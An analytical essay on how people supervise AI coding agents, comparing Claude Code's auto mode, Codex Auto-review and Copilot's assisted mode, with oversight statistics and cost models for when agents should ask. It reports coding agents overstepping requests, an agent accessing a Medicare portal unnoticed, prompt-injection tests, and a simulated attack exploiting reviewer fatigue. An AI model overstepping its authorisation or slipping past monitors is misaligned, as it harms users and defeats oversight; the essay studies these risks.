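In the study, published in February, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval (full auto-approve) in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

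Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who dislikes an edit can refuse it at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the edits go through and presses stop when something looks wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the two trends are separate averages. They would look the same if some experienced users switched off approvals and never looked at the work, while others kept approving by hand and interrupted often.

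The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Both trends cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day. Few people use a coding agent that much unless they like working with one, and those who disliked it had probably stopped using it. Some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people discovering the setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

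All of these people used one company's product, nearly always for software work. Programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### A small rise or a large one?

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same figures. It says that the interruption rate rises "slightly" and that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

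The rise is 80% in relative terms but only four percentage points. The gap in percentage points is wider over a whole session, which typically has about four turns. If interruptions were independent of one another, new users would interrupt in nearly one session in five and experienced users in nearly one in three. But experienced users may have longer turns. If their turns lasted twice as long, they would interrupt slightly less often per minute of the agent's work than new users.

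People can also let a turn finish and then object to the result in their next message. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to log their work in public. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but they pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed.

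The programmers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters, and a language model labelled their messages, so the exact share is uncertain. Because about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, the study is a partial check on Anthropic's findings and a limited guide to other agents.

Experienced users probably still have fewer exchanges with the agent in total. Suppose there are 100 sessions of four turns each, and the agent asks permission once per turn unless auto-approve is on. New users would answer about 320 prompts and interrupt 20 times. Experienced users would answer about 240 prompts and interrupt 36 times, which is 80 fewer prompts and 16 more interruptions. Work like the library upgrade would involve many more prompts per turn, so the drop in prompts would be larger.

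These are counts of events, though, not amounts of time. A user may have watched the agent for ten minutes before she interrupted it. For the turns she did not interrupt, the records don't show whether she was watching closely or away.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. In 500,000 sessions that Anthropic studied, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People interrupted more on complex tasks too, but Claude Code's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

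Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 14% of interruptions, people had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. They were not catching a mistake, so more interruptions do not always mean more oversight.

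Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Both findings could be true, because agents could ask more often than people interrupt them and still ask rarely. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into its result, because the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment, and features such as Plan mode may affect how often it stops. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading them to check its classifications.

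People can also be less involved when tasks are harder. Anthropic found that among agents other companies built on its models through its public API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

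Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced customers, because the customer figures compare people with different amounts of experience, while the internal figures compare one company's sessions before and after the models and the product improved. Employees may also have learned to give better instructions or chosen different tasks. The figures don't show that the hardest tasks came to need less help, because the intervention average isn't limited to those tasks.

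### What people still decide

In June, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each message from a person led to about ten actions by the agent.

The agent took more actions per message when people delegated more decisions. It took about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Delegating the plan therefore leaves the longest gaps between messages, but it also gives the person little say in the direction of the work.

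Knowledge of the task mattered as well. A message from a novice typically set off five actions, and one from an expert set off 12. An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the task but may be new to the agent. If the programmer writes "treat dates without a time zone as London time, and don't change invoices we have already sent", the agent can go further before it needs her again than if she writes "update the date library", because she has already given instructions that would otherwise take several later messages.

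The raw difference exaggerates how much expertise alone explains. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each step up its five-point scale of expertise went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. The comparison is also partly circular, because a model rated people's expertise from the same transcripts and counted skill at directing the agent, such as precise instructions and good corrections, as a sign of expertise.

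### Longer tasks still need help

Very long runs remain rare. Anthropic's February study found that the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users joined. The median turn length hardly changed, so the typical user was not leaving an agent alone for much longer.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, found much less supervision on long runs of Claude Code at other companies. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But the share of time people are active would fall as turns get longer even if people put in the same effort. Two minutes of typing is two thirds of a three-minute turn and about 2% of a 90-minute one. Agents also spend most of some long runs waiting. One ran for over three hours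 because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company post from September, is more informative because it groups the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents by difficulty, measured as the estimated time a person would need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

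The figure is good evidence that people were still involved in long tasks, but it doesn't show how much time they spent on them. A single clarifying sentence counts as much as an hour of correction, and someone who writes one sentence during a task that would have taken her six hours has still saved most of a day. Some tasks might also have succeeded without the intervention. OpenAI used a software classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and left out the uncertain cases.

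The total amount of supervision also depends on the number of agents, as in the capacity formula for robots. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a researcher intervenes half as often per task but starts three times as many tasks, she intervenes 50% more overall.

### Less work, but more demanding

Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it should not touch.

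Permission prompts don't catch these common problems well, because each edit can look fine while the agent is solving the wrong problem. Developers can notice this by watching the agent work, which may be why some of them find watching a better use of their attention than approving each edit. Still, 65% of developers wanted the agent to stop and check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when their instructions were ambiguous.

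How closely developers supervised their agents seems to have depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Two colleagues could therefore supervise the same upgrade very differently, more from habit than from any judgement about its risks.

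Most of the developers (83%) said that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The developers most often found it demanding to understand and review code they had not written (59%) and to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%).

These answers are compatible. The programmer may spend two hours on an upgrade that used to take her six, but those two hours no longer include the easy parts, such as renaming functions, which she could do while thinking about something else. The remaining work is mostly checking, much as it was for Bainbridge's plant operators.

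In the survey, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would be harder than doing the task themselves. But half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% kept or audited records of their agents' actions, so many would have had trouble working out later what an agent had done.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% mentioned firmer limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes.

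### Where the saved attention goes

If each change takes a developer less effort, she can review it more carefully, work shorter hours or make more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a business software company that chose to make more changes. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI tools.

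The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were also active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

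The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

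People were reviewing more in total, even though they were reviewing a smaller share. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, on the assumption that the earlier percentages also held in early 2025.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
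| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read carefully before approving without comment, but they had not found enough time to comment on as large a share of the pull requests they reviewed as before.

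When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Reviewers may have checked them more closely, or the work may have been harder in ways the comparison did not account for.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures do not capture faults that nobody had yet noticed, or whether the code had become harder to maintain. The study also covers a single company with an unusual commitment to AI, where developers chose when to start using the tools. A company with no target to meet might have spent more of the saved time on review.

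Public projects show a less consistent decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share stayed roughly the same. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for most of it. For the people the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than other people's before agents were in use.

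Automated review can relieve human reviewers, but it also gives them the AI's comments to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The results do not support the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with review volume. They also do not establish that it fails to help, because developers who are already overloaded may be the most likely to adopt it.

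Developers interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* delegated reviewing to agents more than any other part of supervision. They first had to decide what the reviewing agents should look for, what should happen when the agents found a problem, and when the cycle of corrections should end. Some developers still reviewed the work themselves after several rounds of automated review, because they thought people and agents catch different errors. Others kept part of the supervision to maintain their own understanding of the code.

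## Why do product makers remove check-ins, and what pushes the other way?

Companies that sell coding agents have also begun to hand supervision to software, partly because their users dislike interruptions. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which lets a second agent answer Codex's permission requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that Codex's restrictions frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. They add that a "personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes" to get permission for a routine web request.

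Long unattended runs also make a capable model more useful. An agent that could work for six hours is of little benefit to its user if it stops for permission every ten minutes. Anthropic makes a similar argument for auto mode, saying it makes models built for long tasks more practical to leave running. Its customer examples are about finished work. Nuro, for instance, has research agents that run overnight and return pull requests for people to review in the morning. Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

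Benchmarks also favour unattended work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that benchmarks are part of why research keeps concentrating on automation, because they mostly measure how accurately an agent completes tasks alone. In a test where nobody can answer, an agent gains nothing by asking a question such as which time zone old invoices should use.

The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first tries the tasks alone. If it falls short of a set pass rate, a standby user starts approving or refusing its actions, then gives advice, and gets more involved each round until the agent passes. This would show how much help an agent needs. But the agent that needed the least help would still look best, so the test would not reward an agent for asking a question that improved a result already good enough to pass.

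Both companies also argue that fewer prompts can be safer, because people turn off protection that interrupts them too often. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside its sandbox. This permission is similar to the broad allow-rules in Claude Code.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an alternative on 24 March, in a preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic called the old default safe but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. All users could choose auto mode from 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*.

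On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on those three plans. By 24 November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan in current versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Users who have set a different default generally keep it.

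The purpose of auto mode changed between March and August. In March, Anthropic said it was for people who would otherwise skip permission checks and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort, but not to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August default also covered people who had been approving actions by hand. Anthropic justified this partly with the experiment in which paid testers refused few dangerous commands, and said it had asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable test for a default, but auto mode could pass it and still be less safe than a programmer who reads her prompts carefully.

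### What passes and what gets blocked

In the billing upgrade, much of the agent's work would never reach the classifier, because the agent can read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review. Anthropic allows these edits because version control keeps the earlier code, so the programmer can inspect and undo them. Most shell commands and network requests go to the classifier unless one of the user's rules covers them. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.

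By default, the classifier lets the agent install packages that the project already lists and make web requests that only read information. It blocks many other actions, including production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside services. So the agent could install the new date library once the project lists it, but it would need clearer authorisation to deploy the new billing service.

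The classifier compares each action with what the user has asked for. It reads her messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead to a bad decision. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until she lifts the restriction. But the restriction can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message, so Anthropic recommends a written deny-rule for a firm guarantee.

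When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It also asks when one of the user's rules requires it, and the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project with its file tools.

Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown before a few deletions, such as removing the user's whole home folder. If the user doesn't answer, it refuses the command and the agent carries on with other work. This is safer than the time limit in the Patriot system, which treated the operators' silence as consent to fire.

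Anthropic has changed these rules since March, and some of the changes mean the agent is stopped less often. The March rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but the November rules allow it unless the push has some other problem. In March, Claude Code ended a run after repeated blocks if there was no way to ask a person. By November, it refused the blocked action and let the agent keep working.

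None of this would catch a wrong guess about the time zone, because the agent makes that mistake through ordinary edits in the project folder, which the classifier does not review. The classifier replaces permission prompts, but auto mode also discourages clarifying questions and has no substitute for the one the programmer most needed to answer.

### Fewer wrongful blocks, more misses

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, on the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier, and on 1,000 made-up attempts to send private data outside the company.

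The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter marks anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reconsiders the marked actions to avoid needless blocks. Anthropic published results with and without the second stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

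The second stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000, but it more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff so that the agent could work with fewer interruptions. Another company, or a hospital using the same product, might reasonably choose a stricter setting.

The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

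In later tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks, then 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately malicious, while the agents in the March cases were trying to help and went too far. The classifier has probably improved, but these tests don't measure how much of the earlier 17% miss rate remains.

Low rates of wrongful blocking can still add up over a session. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block:

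1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Gusto's real rate may differ, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. But false alarms alone could produce the company's figure, so that figure doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything harmful.

### Does removing prompts get more work done?

Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It presents this as a benefit of reducing users' workload and letting tasks run without interruption.

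The figure compares people who adopted auto mode with others, and adopters may have been more productive already. If adopters were already making 20 pull requests a month while their colleagues made 16, they would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect. They may also have had tasks that suited agents better, or managers who pushed them to produce more.

The August rollout offers a better test. From 14 August, new sessions on the Team plan started in auto mode, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Anthropic could compare how output changed on each plan in the following weeks. Enterprise customers differ in other ways, but Anthropic could check whether output on the two plans had followed similar trends in the months before August.

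Even if pull requests did increase, people would not necessarily have less work. A count of pull requests doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing the changes, how large the changes were, or whether anyone needed them. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them. If auto mode has the same effect, extra reviewing by colleagues will offset some of the time that programmers save on prompts.

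Anthropic is now trying to reduce that work too. On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026). The service lets agents review pull requests, fix problems and approve routine changes if the customer's written policy allows it. Anthropic's own policy can let changes to written instructions through without a human reviewer, but may require one reviewer for an ordinary product change and two for the riskiest changes.

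ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. With exactly double the merges and a 40% lower share, the number of reversed changes would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team also had other layers of review. Anthropic warns that the service can miss bugs and security problems, and recommends that most customers first only observe what the service would have approved.

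### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Codex asks less often partly because its commands run in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the sandbox usually confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default. Under the usual "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer of these requests and an automated reviewer as an option. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this option changes only who reviews the requests, not the limits on files and network access.

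Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore reduced interruptions from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which is close to OpenAI's general estimate of about 200.

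The sandbox had already handled 93% of the actions before any model had to review them. It limits the damage an edit can do, though it doesn't prevent unwise edits. A company that wants fewer prompts can start by restricting what the agent can reach. OpenAI does this with its own staff too. *Running Codex safely* describes internal settings that turn on Auto-review but keep Codex in a sandbox and require approval for unfamiliar websites.

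In OpenAI's safety tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real cases in March, but because the two tests used different kinds of cases, the rates are little help in judging which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and cannot check actions that stay inside the sandbox. They want other kinds of monitoring alongside it, especially to detect a model that hides its intentions.

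GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, involves people more. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, citing GitHub's changelog, that Copilot's assisted mode became generally available on 26 October 2026. In this mode, a language model approves commands, file access and web addresses that it classifies as clearly safe, and the user decides on anything else.

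| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Copilot, assisted mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes, in most new terminal and VS Code sessions (November) | No (May) | No, the user turns it on (October) |
| If the reviewer does not approve | The agent looks for another way | The agent looks for another way | The action waits for a person |
| When the user is usually asked | After three blocks in a row or twenty in total | When the agent finds no safer way to continue | Whenever an action is not clearly safe |

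Copilot's design should produce more prompts than Claude Code's or Codex's for the same set of actions, but only about actions that a model could not clear. These prompts may deserve more attention than forty routine requests. They will still interrupt a long run, while Claude Code and Codex can often keep working after a refusal. Programmers may therefore prefer Copilot's approach when they are at their desks and the other approach when they are away.

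### Pressure to keep people involved

Customers and their administrators can slow the removal of check-ins. A company can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for all its staff, and businesses that use Copilot can disable the assisted mode or stop people from approving everything at once.

Evidence that agents overstep when they aren't required to ask could strengthen the pressure to keep check-ins. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. When the researchers removed one sentence requiring the user's consent, the share of Claude Code runs that went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. Other differences between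 the products could explain part of that gap, but the change within Claude Code suggests that an instruction to get consent can affect what an agent attempts, as well as who approves it.

Vendors also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even when permission checks were switched off, so most of the difference seems to come from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

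Even a worthwhile safety check can be too annoying to keep in its first form. Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code lists a new prompt on 3 November that appeared before the agent sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic replaced it with a narrower rule that refuses certain commands without asking, explaining that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt. But in the same period it added prompts elsewhere, including one before the agent edits an organisation's centrally managed settings.

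Incidents can influence product makers more than users' annoyance with check-ins does. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a long-running internal model despite a strong commercial reason to keep it working, and later brought it back only with added monitoring. Extra monitoring doesn't have to mean more questions for the user, because other people or software can watch a run without stopping it.

A company that removes prompts because it can review the work later still relies on somebody noticing problems in time to limit the harm. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI didn't learn of the access until August, so for about two months it couldn't respond, whatever records the agent had left.

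### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit each system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

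These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The billing upgrade would probably fall outside Article 14, because ordinary software maintenance is not one of the listed uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall within it, but the Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. An employer could use an agent that rarely asks for permission, provided a trained person can understand its rankings, overrule them and stop the agent. Having an employee approve every ranking without reading it would be a poor way to meet the same duty.

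## When is it worth stopping to ask?

European law leaves the people who build and use an agent to decide which of its actions it should stop to ask about. They can weigh the time and attention a question takes against the harm it is likely to prevent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) makes this comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

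LookOut read each message a user opened and estimated the chance, g, that the user wanted to make an appointment or see the calendar. It could then go ahead, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it was for the user, and weighted the utilities by their probabilities:

expected utility of acting = g × (utility if wanted) + (1 − g) × (utility if unwanted)

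Asking and doing nothing have the same formula with different utilities, and the best option is the one with the highest result. These utilities are invented to show how it works:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing when g is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 75%, and go ahead when it is above 75%. Asking is not the best outcome in either column, but it is fairly good in both, so it is the best choice when it is unclear which column applies.

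The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Users could also set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

### The rule in minutes

The programmer with the billing service has already given her coding agent a job, so the agent mostly has to choose between acting and asking. Let p be the chance that its next action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the chance that the programmer catches the error when asked, and k the loss from asking.

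If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the programmer certainly pays k, and she still suffers the loss if the action is wrong and she misses the error. Asking is therefore better when

k + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × c > k

This version assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that she never refuses a harmless action by mistake.

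Suppose an agent gets 1% of a certain type of action wrong, and each error takes 600 minutes to repair. Asking a person first takes 2 minutes, including the time she needs to get back to her own work. If she catches 80% of errors, a question saves 0.01 × 600 × 0.8 = 4.8 minutes on average. That is more than the 2 minutes it takes, so the agent should ask.

If she catches only 13.6% of the errors, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, a question prevents about 0.8 minutes of repairs on average but takes 2 minutes to answer, so it is not worth asking. With these values of p, L and k, she has to catch at least a third of the errors for a question to be worth asking.

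The result is sensitive to k, which is connected to c. Someone who clicks "approve" after a few seconds catches little, but she also spends little time, so asking her could still be worthwhile if it did not disrupt her other work. Reading more carefully catches more but takes longer. It would be a mistake to combine a careful reader's catch rate with the time a quick click takes.

The rule also helps explain why more autonomy can mean more or fewer questions. A more self-sufficient agent makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p and makes each question less worthwhile. But people tend to give a better agent bigger jobs and wider permissions, which can raise L. If the chance of an error falls to a tenth while the loss grows tenfold, the case for asking is as strong as before.

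### When attention runs out

So far c has stayed constant, but people may check less carefully as requests accumulate. In that case, each question also makes the later ones less useful.

As an illustration, suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. If it asks about all 200, the first dangerous prompt comes early and the other three come after more than 50 prompts. If the programmer did only as well as Anthropic's testers, who refused about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, she would catch

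0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32

dangerous actions on average. If the agent asks about only 20 actions, and these include three of the dangerous ones, all the prompts come early and she catches

3 × 0.17 = 0.51

The second policy catches about 60% more dangerous actions with a tenth of the prompts. But both are poor protection, because on average about three and a half of the four dangerous actions go ahead under either policy.

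Asking less often beats asking about everything only if the shorter list includes at least two of the four dangerous actions. If the agent chose its 20 questions at random, they would include only 0.4 dangerous actions on average, and the programmer would catch 0.07. Her attention matters even more. If she caught 80% of the dangerous actions on the list of 20, she would stop 2.4 of the four.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

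Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines the same trade-off with a larger model. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, n, reaches a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one is

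r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. He then varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions to send for review so that the least danger got through.

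| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was never the safest policy. But the best policy still sent about two thirds of actions to a person, so the result doesn't support agents that hardly ever ask. Turan labeled two thirds of the actions dangerous. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share to send to a person could be very different.

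The result depends on the guard as well as on fatigue. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so each extra review adds some protection. Sending fewer actions for review helps only if the guard can identify harmless ones and leave them out, which saves the reviewer's attention for the dangerous ones. If the guard chose at random, reviewing everything would be safest, as in the example with 200 actions.

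An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% stopped it every time until the number of harmless actions reached about 100. But after about 250, both guards failed about 80% of the time.

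Turan's paper simulates a reviewer whose fatigue curve he assumed and did not fit to anyone's behaviour, so the finding that too much review can reduce safety follows largely from the assumptions. He acknowledges this and proposes a study with people as the next step. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The model is still useful because it shows that fewer prompts are safer only if reviewers tire and the guard is reasonably good at choosing when to ask.

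### Questions that only the user can answer

A programmer answering a permission prompt has to find a mistake in something the agent has already decided. When the agent asks a clarifying question instead, she can answer without studying a command, because she only has to supply something she knows and the agent doesn't, such as which time zone the old invoices should use. That is likely to make c much higher. p is also higher when the instruction leaves several options open.

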